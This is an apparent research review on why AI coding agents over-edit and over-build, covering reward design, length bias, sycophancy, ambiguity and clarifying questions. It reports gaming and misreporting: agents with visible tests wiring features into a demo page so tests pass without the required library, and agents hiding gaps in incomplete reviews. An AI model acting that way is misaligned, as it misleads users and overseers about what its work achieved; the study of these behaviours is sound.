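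| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 22% |

The results only partly fit the idea that each model has a general tendency to do more or less work. Luna and Terra fit it because their patches had the least unneeded code and they skipped files most often. But Sol read every file far more often than Sonnet 5, although their patches had about the same amount of unneeded code. Opus 5's patches had the most unneeded code of the five, yet it left files unread in 61% of its reviews. Five models, working in different harnesses on the two benchmarks, are too few to settle whether such a tendency exists.

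On larger tasks, the fault seems better described as badly allocated effort than as too much effort. In the donation run, the model spent effort on 267 tests, and a small part of that effort would have been enough to ask whether the feature was needed. If allocation is the problem, reducing total effort is a crude remedy, because it may remove useful checks along with useless ones. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) suggests how much thoroughness can matter. This version of the benchmark has larger tasks than the previous one and gives more weight to unstated requirements. Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The larger tasks may explain part of both drops.

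When a task needs only a one-line fix, an agent that has found the fault, corrected it and checked the result usually has nothing useful left to do, so anything it adds after that is excess.

Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents would cover more if told how to work. They compared runs in which six Claude and GPT models had to hand parts of the review to subagents with runs in which the models had to do everything themselves. Both families were more likely to reach every file with subagents. Delegation adds resources as well as redirecting them, but the result confirms that the models were capable of fuller reviews. Delegation didn't make their reports more reliable. When a delegated review was still incomplete, every model failed to disclose the gap at least 83% of the time, so a user who wants to know where the effort went has to check the record of the run.

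## Why models do more than was asked

Training often rewards coding models for passing tests, regardless of the patch's length. More experiments support this explanation for unneeded work than any other. Other proposed causes are the way training treats long answers, users who keep asking for more, ambiguous requests, and old instructions in the prompt. More than one cause can affect the same request.

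### A reward that ignores the extras

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For code, according to Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, the common recipe scores only whether the finished program passes its tests. Any addition that raises the chance of passing is then worth making. If each token also had a small cost c, an addition would have to earn back what it used:

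```
without a cost:  reward = chance of passing
with a cost:     reward = chance of passing − c × tokens
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first attempt passes 90% of the time, and each further check uses 500 tokens and halves the remaining chance of failure. A penalty of c = 0.00002 per token comes to 0.01 per check. The first three checks raise the chance of passing by 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, which all exceed the penalty. The fourth adds only 0.00625, so the model should stop after three. Without the penalty, even the tenth check is worthwhile, although it adds only about 0.0001. If a one-line fix passes 99% of the time unchecked, the first check adds only 0.005, so the penalty makes it not worth running. Without the penalty, the model should still run that check and continue with more.

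Real training estimates the reward from a handful of attempts, so it would barely detect a gain of 0.0001. The argument therefore predicts weak pressure to keep adding and no pressure to stop. It explains less about additions that can't affect the tests, such as the document in the shop example. The reward doesn't explain why a model writes that document, though it does explain why training doesn't remove the habit.

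Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to fix programs that each had one faulty line, rewarding it only for passing tests. After the pass rate levelled off, the average edit on the training tasks grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. When the researchers asked the model to fix 1,512 programs that had no bug, it returned 30.6% of them unchanged before the training and 19.3% after it. Larger models with 9 and 27 billion parameters changed in the same direction. Every training program was broken, so returning the code unchanged could never earn a reward.

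*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The paper counted a repair as precise if it passed the tests and changed no more than the reference repair. Training the model only to pass tests raised its pass rate on Python bugs from 86.3% to 89.8%, but precise repairs fell from 60.7% to 47.4%. In Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, the pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, while precise repairs fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

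In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, training with a test-only reward made edits less precise, but the models over-edited before it began. On new tasks, the share of changed lines that the repair needed fell at all three model sizes, for example from 49.8% to 43.2% in the largest. The 4-billion-parameter model changed 15.3 lines per one-line bug before the training and 13.8 after it. The 9-billion model also changed slightly fewer lines, and the 27-billion model slightly more. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that the reward is the root cause of over-editing. The models had already gone through their maker's own training, which may have included the same kind of reward, so the experiment can't show where the over-editing started.

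### When the agent can see the test results

Agents also build different things depending on what they can check, without any change in training. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table. The original used React, and the agent had to deliver a reusable library for Angular, another web framework. The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser and compared it with the original. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use it.

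In six runs the agent had no access to the tests. It delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs it could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not the test code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

Runs often got near-perfect scores even though the library was missing or the demo didn't fully use it. Ma and colleagues inspected four functions of the table: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. In seven of the twelve runs, the agent had written at least one of these straight into the demo page. Sometimes the library also contained its own unused version, and the tests still passed when the researchers disabled it. One run produced no library, only a demo in a single file of 1,758 lines.

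When the agent could run the tests, it did unneeded work (the duplicated functions) and left other work undone (the missing library). Claude also wrote no test files in any of its six runs with the 222 tests, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without them. That may be partly sensible, since an agent with a good set of tests has less need for its own, but a library that other programmers will maintain should still come with tests.

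Telling models to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal" had mixed results. Claude built all four functions into the library in all three runs with this instruction, compared with one of three under looser instructions. In both runs where GPT-5.5 had this instruction and used the tests, it moved functions into the demo.

A reward based only on tests would teach this behaviour, but it is an inference that training with such rewards produced it. Ma and colleagues studied finished products, in 18 runs on one task, and leave that question open.

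### Long answers in training

Early chat models learned partly from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then trained the chat model to score well on it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by their length. On one set of questions, judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. On a set of conversations, the figures were 64% with the length rule and 63% with normal training.

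The judges were language models simulating human preferences, and they may have favoured long answers themselves. The chat models had 7 billion parameters and wrote ordinary prose. The experiment explains why chat models of that period became wordy, but it provides little evidence about 2026 coding agents trained largely on test results.

A second length effect comes from the arithmetic of newer training methods. GRPO, a method that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1-Zero, samples a group of answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds or falls short of the group's average. Training raises the probability of every token in an above-average answer and lowers it in a below-average one, and GRPO divides this push by the answer's length:

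```
push on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer
```

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token gets a push of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as strongly, and over many rounds the model's wrong answers can grow longer. Among right answers, training favors the short ones, because their tokens get a larger positive push.

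Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose original formula doesn't include it. Their revised method, Dr. GRPO, removes the division and an adjustment that gave extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. In tests on mathematics with a small Qwen model, wrong answers became substantially shorter and accuracy held up. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Developers had often taken such growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

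Other papers support the mechanism, though the effect they measure can be small. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong answers together leads to longer outputs than training on right answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 281 to 295 tokens, while right answers stayed at 212.

Several newer methods have changed the division. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that DAPO divides by the group's total number of tokens, so every token in the group has the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists Dr. GRPO and seven other methods that drop the division by length. But according to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias has a stronger effect in GSPO, a later method, where it tends to make answers shorter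 because successful answers dominate the updates.

Length bias therefore doesn't explain the long patch in the shop well. A model fixes such a bug correctly almost every time, and among correct answers the division favours short ones. Length bias better explains why an agent writes thousands of tokens about a problem it can't solve. Even there, applying it to Claude or GPT models is an inference, since their makers haven't published the details of their training.

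### Complying with every request

An agent may also do unneeded work because the user asks for it. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). A request to refactor has no natural end, because some part of the code could always be organised differently.

The researchers used 60 Java programs that were already in good shape: 50 textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A language model played a developer who asked for more refactoring in each of ten turns and never said what to change or why. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. They left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

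The first edit was usually worthwhile. Standard measures of complexity and maintainability improved sharply after it and then hardly changed, while the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another. All five models still kept editing. On the algorithms, Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average, and Sonnet 4.6 after about five. The GPT models usually continued until about the tenth turn. Before first stopping, the models had changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original program contained. On the much longer student projects, they had changed 0.47 to 0.88 times as many.

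Agents that stopped editing often resumed when the simulated developer asked again. In most of the turns without an edit, the agent had explicitly refused, for example by saying it would not refactor the code again. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms, but after its first stop it changed more lines than any other model, 6.7 times the size of the original program.

Agents sometimes edited the code in the same turn that they apparently declared the work finished. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 did this in 71.7% of turns with such a declaration. The researchers found these declarations by searching for typical phrases, so the figure may include turns in which the model called one part of the program finished and improved another.

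Jiang and colleagues found that more reasoning did not help. They ran GPT-5.5 ten times at each of five effort settings on a single algorithm, and it made substantial edits at every setting. At higher effort, it more often removed code it had added earlier or restored code it had deleted. A simulated expert who gave concrete directions caused more editing than the novice did, which is less surprising because the expert had specified something to change.

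These results show that the models rarely stick to a judgement that the code is good enough. They don't show that the models add things nobody requested, because the developer asked for every round of changes. The setting is also deliberately extreme, since few people ask for the same refactoring ten times. The researchers didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards. They connect the behaviour with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with the user, which earlier research traces to training on human approval. This explanation is also an inference, because the experiment didn't vary the training.

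A request to fix a program implies that it has a bug, so a compliant model will look for something to change. When Zhan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to fix correct programs, it returned only 48.0% of them unchanged and broke 9.3% with its edits. Compliance may not be the only reason, because a model trained only on broken programs also learns that an edit is always necessary.

### Covering several readings at once

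When a request is vague, a model can do extra work to cover more than one interpretation. Suppose 60% of the people who send the shop owner's bug report want only the fix, and 40% also want a test. A patch without a test satisfies 60% of them. If nobody minds an extra file, a patch with a test satisfies everyone. A grader who counts a missing piece as a failure and an extra piece as harmless will always rate the larger patch at least as highly as the smaller one. The reasoning is the same as in the reward argument, except that the uncertainty is about what the user wants rather than what the tests check.

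The evidence for this cause is indirect. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible repair. Models tended to over-edit most when the bug concerned slice bounds, which determine the part of a list that a program uses. They also repaired these bugs most often, 87.4% of the time, so difficulty doesn't explain the large edits. Zhu and colleagues think the reason is ambiguity, since a wrong boundary could be a one-character slip or a sign that the function needs more checks on its input.

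Among 530 working repairs that changed far more than necessary, 64.2% added broad validation or fallbacks, 63.2% solved the task in a new way when a local correction would have been enough, and 23.6% added features such as plots or reports. Some repairs did more than one of these. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if the user had asked for robust code, which fits the long patch in the shop.

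But ambiguity can't be the only cause, because models respond very differently to identical text. One function needed only a one-line change to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including code to validate the input and convert data types. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models. Among those whose repairs always passed, the typical number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

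The experiments with incomplete word problems showed that models also reason longer when a necessary number is missing, but reasoning longer is different from building two versions of something. No experiment has yet separated the code that serves the user's intended interpretation from the code that serves another plausible one, so the idea that models deliberately cover several interpretations is still an inference from the kinds of code they add.

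### Instructions written for an older model

Companies that build products on a language model write standing instructions for it and often keep them when they change models. An older model that rarely checked its work may have needed a line such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task". Claude Opus 5 checks its work by default, so the same line makes it check again. Anthropic tells customers to remove such lines, including requests to double-check an answer or have a subagent verify it, and reports that removing them reduces wasted tokens without lowering quality.

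Some harnesses add another check by running a separate verification step after the model has finished, and Anthropic says this causes the same problem. In the shop example, the agent would get the same result three times, first when it tries `page_count` on 45 and 40 orders on its own initiative, again when it repeats the check because its instructions require one, and finally in the harness's verification step.

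Customers have a good reason to keep old instructions, because Anthropic also tells them that Opus 5 works well with prompts written for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. If a prompt still produces good results, customers can't tell from those results that part of it has become unnecessary, and they see the extra cost only on their bill.

Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. This cause requires the least speculation about training, since the model is following an instruction. It is also the easiest to test, because a customer can delete the line, run the same tasks again, and compare the results and token use. Users usually can't see the instruction, so they may blame the model for work that the product's developer requested. This cause can't explain over-verification in products whose instructions never mention checking.

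### Changing the reward

If a reward that ignores excess helps to cause unneeded work, a reward that counts it should reduce the excess without making the model fail more often. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, another small open model, with the following reward:

```
tests fail:  reward = −0.2
tests pass:  reward = 0.1 − excess
```

The excess is the proportion of the function that the model changed beyond the smallest repair. The penalty for it is so severe that a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a repair that fails. On kinds of bugs that didn't occur in training, a model trained only for correctness passed 73.5% of the tasks, with an average excess of 0.189. A model trained with the penalty passed 78.2%, and the average excess fell to 0.050.

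The higher pass rate may not carry over to ordinary programming. The researchers made each bug by altering a correct program, so undoing the alteration was always a correct repair, and rewarding small edits also guided the model towards the right answer. On real Java bugs, which are a fairer test, the trained model changed 35.3 tokens per successful repair instead of 51.9, and its pass rate stayed about the same, at 7.0% compared with 7.4%. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model also made smaller edits, with a pass rate of 14.5% compared with 14.9%. The penalty reduced over-editing without noticeably changing the pass rate, although both models repaired very few of the bugs with or without it.

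Zhu and colleagues also tried training the model to copy minimal repairs, without a reward. It repaired 93.2% of the familiar kinds of bugs but only 45.8% of the new kinds, and its score on a general coding benchmark fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. After training with the reward, the benchmark score was 33.2%.

In another experiment, the researchers left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters. This reduced the excess almost as much, to 0.051. They infer that minimal editing is largely a preference the model can learn, not a new coding skill. This supports the view that over-editing is a separate problem from lack of ability, at least for small bugs.

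Ke and colleagues applied their penalty more cautiously, only to correct repairs and only when enough of the model's attempts at the same bug succeeded. On Python bugs, the 7-billion-parameter model had a pass rate of 91.2%, slightly higher than with test-only training, and its precise repairs rose from 47.4% to 81.6%. A 3-billion-parameter version's pass rate fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while its precise repairs roughly doubled.

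A penalty on size can still discourage necessary edits. Zhan and colleagues found that smaller edits were only slightly more likely to pass the tests, with a correlation of 0.13 to 0.14. They therefore designed a reward based partly on which changed lines repair the fault. Two-thirds of the reward depends on the tests, and one-third on how completely the model repaired the faults and how few unnecessary lines it changed. For 1,205 new tasks, each with one faulty line, the table compares this reward with test-only training and with Ke and colleagues' penalty. Each cell gives the pass rate and average number of changed lines.

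| Model | Before training | Tests only | Tests and edit size | Tests and needed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5%, 15.3 | 55.1%, 13.8 | 53.3%, 3.7 | 55.3%, 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2%, 13.7 | 63.9%, 11.9 | 59.3%, 3.5 | 62.5%, 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9%, 7.4 | 76.3%, 7.9 | 77.3%, 2.7 | 79.3%, 2.6 |

Compared with test-only training, the size penalty lowered the pass rates of the two smaller models by 2 to 5 percentage points but did not lower the largest model's. The more selective reward kept nearly all the gains from test-only training and reduced the edits further. It also made the models better at leaving correct programs alone, although training included none. The 9-billion-parameter model returned 51.6% of them unchanged, up from 36.6% before training.

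The improvement carried over to whole projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter model solved 32.7% of the tasks with the selective reward and 28.1% with test-only training. Its working patches had 29% more changed lines than the developers' patches, compared with 58% more after test-only training. The difference was small for the 27-billion-parameter model, whose patches had 42% more changed lines with the selective reward and 47% more with test-only training. Before either kind of training, the figure for that model was 62%, so training on tests alone made its patches smaller, which is the opposite of what the simple reward argument predicts.

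A larger model can pick up some of this restraint without training. Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the 9-billion-parameter model's written reasoning about a bug. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's edited lines that were necessary for the repair rose by 4.6 points, and its pass rate rose by 1.2 points. In the reasoning, the smaller model often quoted the faulty line and considered whether each edit was worthwhile, which may have helped.

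Other researchers have trained models toward the same aim in different ways. *CROCODIL* (2026) multiplies the test score by the similarity between the old and new code, so a failed edit scores zero and a complete rewrite scores low even if it works. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains models on example repairs, marking which tokens to preserve. Compared with ordinary training on examples, this raised the share of bugs repaired at the first attempt by up to 65.6% in relative terms and shortened edits by up to 32.6%. Even so, one model repaired only 10.1% of the bugs in a set of real Java programs.

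Penalties on the length of answers have worked less consistently. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues subtracted points for long answers during training on human preferences. In two of their three settings, training failed because the reward stopped improving. In the third, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred them to the normally trained model's answers only 44% of the time. The more recent experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues worked much better, probably because it penalised only the reasoning that came after the model had decided whether information was missing. Ke and colleagues' penalty also applies only once the model can do the task. These results suggest that a penalty does the least damage when it doesn't apply to the work leading up to a correct answer.

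Changing the reward can reduce unneeded edits, but this doesn't prove that the old reward caused them, because training could also remove a habit the model had learned from human-written code. The experiments also used models far smaller than Claude Opus or GPT-6 Astra, and trained them mainly on small bugs with known fixes. A new feature rarely has a single smallest version, so this kind of reward has nothing obvious to compare the patch with.

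Goel and colleagues suggest a method that doesn't require knowing the smallest repair. Agents write most unneeded code as part of the fix itself, so developers could take example runs and remove the code that isn't needed to pass the tests before training a model on them. The researchers haven't tried this, and the quality of the tests would limit it, since the researchers' stricter check kept some of the code that the tests had marked as unneeded. A model trained on the trimmed examples might learn to ignore unusual inputs that no test covers.

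## Asking the user before building

Users can't retrain a model, but they can remove one cause of unneeded work by saying which of several possible things they want. They often don't notice that they have left this out, so the agent may have to ask.

In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang gives the example of a command-line calculator. A short script is enough for personal use, but a version meant for release needs automated tests.

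### From a vague request to one reading

Suppose the shop's owner writes "add an export for orders." The agent first has to notice that the request is ambiguous. The owner may want to download all the shop's orders for an accountant, or may want customers to be able to download their own.

Next, the agent checks whether the project already contains the answer. A line about year-end accounts in the list of planned work would be enough. The agent may also find that the feature already exists, although in the charity app described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 found the existing donation feature and built a second one anyway.

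If the files don't show which reading is right, the agent judges whether the two readings lead to materially different work. Here they do, because the accountant's export needs a page that only the owner can open, and the customers' export needs a check that prevents anyone from downloading another person's orders. The file format is also undecided, but changing it later would take a minute, so the agent can pick one and mention it in its closing message.

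The agent then asks one question, "Is this export for you or for your customers?", and builds only the version the answer calls for. Anthropic's suggested instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 similarly tell the model to make routine choices itself and check in only when different readings of a request would lead to "materially different work".

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates most of these steps for small programming tasks. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It drops questions that don't concern required behaviour and questions that the request already answers, but for the latter it must cite the passage containing the answer. For each remaining question, the model writes three programs per answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if two of the three programs for that answer agree on it. The method keeps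 a question if its two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. The model then asks the user these questions one at a time, up to five, and skips any that earlier replies have made unnecessary.

The researchers tried this on 419 vague tasks and 80 complete ones, and compared the models' questions with a reference list. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked few questions, and 59% of them matched the list but covered only 15% of it. With the new method, 50% of its questions matched, and they covered 37% of the list. The method has the model look for the answer in the request before asking. When the researchers removed that step for GPT-5-mini, the share of its questions that matched fell from 36% to 26%.

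Fang and colleagues measured the quality of the questions, not the amount of code that followed. Their criterion is looser than "materially different work", since a question passes if even one output would differ, however easy that would be to change later. It would also exclude the question of whether the shop's bug fix should include a test, because adding a test doesn't change what the program does.

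### When a question is worth the interruption

Whether to ask depends on how likely the agent's best guess is to be wrong, how much a wrong guess would cost, and how much the question itself costs:

```
ask if:  chance of a wrong guess × cost of rework > cost of interrupting
```

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) makes the same comparison by defining the value of clarification as the expected loss without it minus the burden of asking.

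In this example with invented numbers, the agent's best guess is wrong 30% of the time. Answering a question takes the user 5 minutes, including the time needed to get back to other work. A wrong guess wastes 10 minutes of the user's time on a ten-minute task and 240 minutes on a one-day task. The agent could also build for both readings of the request, but the user would then have to review and remove the second version, which takes 4 minutes on the small task and 120 on the large one.

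| Option | Ten-minute task | One-day task |
|---|---|---|
| Build the likelier reading and state the assumption | 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes | 0.3 × 240 = 72 minutes |
| Ask first | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Build for both readings | 4 minutes | 120 minutes |

On the small task, the agent should state its assumption and carry on. If there are only two readings and the agent picks the likelier one, it has at most a 50% chance of being wrong, so the expected rework is at most 5 minutes and asking doesn't save time on average. On the one-day task, asking saves time on average once the guess has more than about a 2% chance of being wrong (5 / 240).

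Building for both readings is the worst choice on the large task, but it can be the best one when the extra piece is tiny. One focused test for the shop's bug fix takes perhaps a minute to read, which is less than the 3 minutes of expected rework. Building for both isn't possible when the readings exclude each other, since an agent can't both delete old orders and archive them.

An agent that asks whenever its confidence is low uses only the first number in the rule, so it would interrupt the user as readily over a ten-minute task as over a day-long task. That number is also the hardest to estimate, because an agent can't put a probability on a choice it hasn't noticed.

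### How much the answers help

Raters who compare a clarifying question with a direct answer may mark the question down because it answers nothing. To address this, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) trained models on preferences that covered two turns of a conversation, in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. These models did better at question answering than models trained on single-turn preferences, and they could learn when a clarifying question was worthwhile. The tests involved no programming and didn't measure unneeded work. A more recent training method, *CLEAT* (2026), produced an agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases. Those figures cover only the decision to ask, not the work that follows.

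*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as coding agents, using GPT-4o to rewrite the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as short summaries without the important details. The models worked from the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with an instruction to question a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full issue. Asking questions raised every model's resolve rate over the summary alone, by up to 74% in relative terms. When Claude Sonnet 4 could ask questions, it reached 89% of the rate it achieved with the full issue.

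Asking questions didn't shorten the runs. Sonnet 4 averaged 65 steps without questions and 75 with them, and Qwen 3 Coder averaged about 65 either way. The comparison for Sonnet 4 is rough because the researchers ran it without questions on only 100 of the issues. They used fewer issues because the model explored so much and tried so many solutions that the runs became expensive. The researchers didn't measure how much unneeded code the models wrote.

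The user also has to be able to answer the question. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig found that only about 37% of GPT-5's questions had an answer in the full version of the issue. For example, a user can share an error log but probably can't say in what order a program's internal components run. On the invented one-day task, a question with a 37% chance of a usable answer would save an expected 27 minutes of rework (0.37 × 72), still well above the 5 minutes it takes to ask.

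The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write questions that were relevant and answerable. An agent solved 36.8% of 250 vague issues with this model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three issues. But the smaller model asked fewer questions, 3.0 per issue compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When the researchers removed the training reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4%, hardly more than with no questions. The study measured success and the burden on the user, but not surplus work.

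The answers matter much more on larger projects. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it decides it knows enough, then builds the software without further help. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated human questions. The table shows the share of tasks solved. The HiL-Bench results cover only the programming half, where a task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

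| Study and model | No questions | With questions | Complete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues, questions by GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 9.4% | 69.1% |
| Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | near 0% | 1.3% | 67.3% |

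HiL-Bench results are so low partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass, and Opus 4.6 resolved only about a third of them. Many of the gaps also become visible only after the agent starts exploring, whereas the Upwork tasks came with an instruction to clarify the important details. Models seem to benefit much more from answers when they are told to ask than when they have to notice for themselves that something is missing. Training can improve this. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well, it asked better questions and solved more tasks.

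Even with the instruction, agents stopped asking early. When they started to build, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. Neither benchmark measured whether the agents built things nobody wanted, although Li and colleagues recorded costs.

### Whether asking saves work

No experiment has yet compared how much unneeded code agents put in their patches when they can and can't ask questions about the same vague requests. The claim that asking prevents over-engineered patches is therefore an inference, though there is some evidence about wasted tokens and steps.

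*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each model attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the context was unclear, for example because the request didn't say which data source to use, the agents used about 66,600 (62%) more tokens per run. They succeeded in 24% of those runs, compared with 77% on the complete versions. Some of the extra tokens probably went into finding and comparing possible sources.

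The agents could ask questions, but nobody replied. To estimate the effect of replies, the researchers replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version. For unclear context, this raised the success rate by 8 percentage points but saved at most 7,700 tokens per run. The saving is probably small because the agents seldom asked. In three of the harnesses, about one run in ten contained a question, and in the fourth, NullClaw, about one in four did. When the goal was missing, the estimated token use rose by 17,800, because an agent that learned the goal would then have to do the work.

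Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured waste more directly in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026). They gave an agent 84 vague tasks and automatically supplied the missing information at a fixed point, from 10% to 90% of the run's expected length. They counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before receiving the information and did not take it when it had complete instructions from the start. On SWE-Bench Pro, a 2025 benchmark of code repairs in real projects, wasted actions rose from 0.7 when the information came earliest to 10.4 when it came latest. These figures are upper limits, because some of those actions may have been useful exploration.

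### Before, during or after the work

The longer a model waits to ask, the more work it wastes, but asking immediately isn't always best. In one test by Trinh and colleagues on HiL-Bench's database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it had only the task description and the tool for asking, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. In experiments by Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to look through the code before asking. It obtained nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder but asked four questions per issue, compared with Qwen's six.

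Once an agent has looked around, it seems better for it to ask all its questions before it writes code. When Li and colleagues let two models alternate between asking questions and coding on the Upwork tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. The researchers suspect that the models confused abandoned assumptions with current requirements.

How quickly an answer loses its value depends on what information is missing. On MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of tasks with unfamiliar tools, Gulati and colleagues found that information about the goal raised the success rate from 40% to 78% when it arrived 10% of the way through the task. When it arrived 30% of the way through, the success rate was 50%, and at 70% it no longer helped. Late information was more useful for coding. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal near the end still succeeded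 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it and 86% for those that learned it early. Each of these figures is based on only about 20 combinations of model and task.

For a long task, this evidence best supports interviewing the user before the work starts. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by staff member Thariq Shihipar, recommends that the model ask one question at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the architecture. For things users recognise only when they see them, such as a page layout, it suggests a quick mock-up with fake data, so that the user can react before the agent changes the real program.

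Checkpoints during the work limit how much an agent can build on a misunderstanding of the request. Anthropic's *Get the most from Claude Opus 4.6* warns that this model may act without asking for confirmation, and suggests telling it to pause after each major step. A lower effort setting also makes Claude return to the user sooner. But every checkpoint interrupts the user, even when nothing is wrong. At 5 minutes each, eight checkpoints in a one-day task take 40 minutes, while one good question at the start takes 5. Shihipar's guide has the agent handle surprises without interrupting the user, by choosing the conservative option, recording it in a file of deviations and continuing.

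The agent can also do everything that doesn't depend on the answer and ask at the end. Anthropic recommends this for Fable 5.1 when a question comes up partway and a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless. Otherwise, the model should state its assumption and continue. In the export example, both readings require code that turns orders into spreadsheet rows, so the agent could write that first and then ask who should be able to download the file. This works less well when the goal is unclear, because almost all of the work then depends on the answer.

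OpenAI similarly instructs GPT-6 Astra to prepare a concrete result before it asks, so that the user's approval is the final step. This makes sense for publishing a finished website. For a ten-minute change, showing users the finished version may even be the clearest way to ask whether it is what they want. But if the model misreads a request that takes a day to complete, the user may not find out until the work is done.

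### Approving a plan

Many users ask for a written plan and approve it before the agent changes anything. The plan shows how the agent interpreted the request, including choices it would not have asked about. It can prevent unneeded work only if the user can spot what doesn't belong.

In Monospace Mentor's *AI can be a great help in doing the wrong thing well* (2026), Jochen Lillich describes building a small interactive website with a coding agent. He had just added a connection to the streaming service Twitch when the agent proposed a follow-up task to make the connection more resilient. The proposal mentioned durable ownership records, cleanup tombstones and operation fencing. Lillich writes that he didn't understand a word of it, but he trusted the model and approved.

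The first attempt took hours, and a separate agent that reviewed the result judged it too flawed to save. Lillich ordered a second attempt in smaller pieces, which appeared to succeed. It produced a lot of new code and tests for every situation he could think of, and even a procedure for when Twitch issues an access token but the website fails to store it. Lillich then asked for a critical review of whether the everyday benefit justified the extra maintenance. The answer was a clear no, so he had lost a day on the feature.

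In terms of the decision rule, asking for Lillich's approval interrupted him without making a wrong guess less likely. Breaking the work into smaller pieces didn't help either, because it made the agent better at building something the website didn't need. Asking him which reading he meant wouldn't have helped, since the agent had proposed the task and there was no request to misread. Lillich found the excess by asking whether the website needed the work at all, and he could have asked that before the agent wrote any code.

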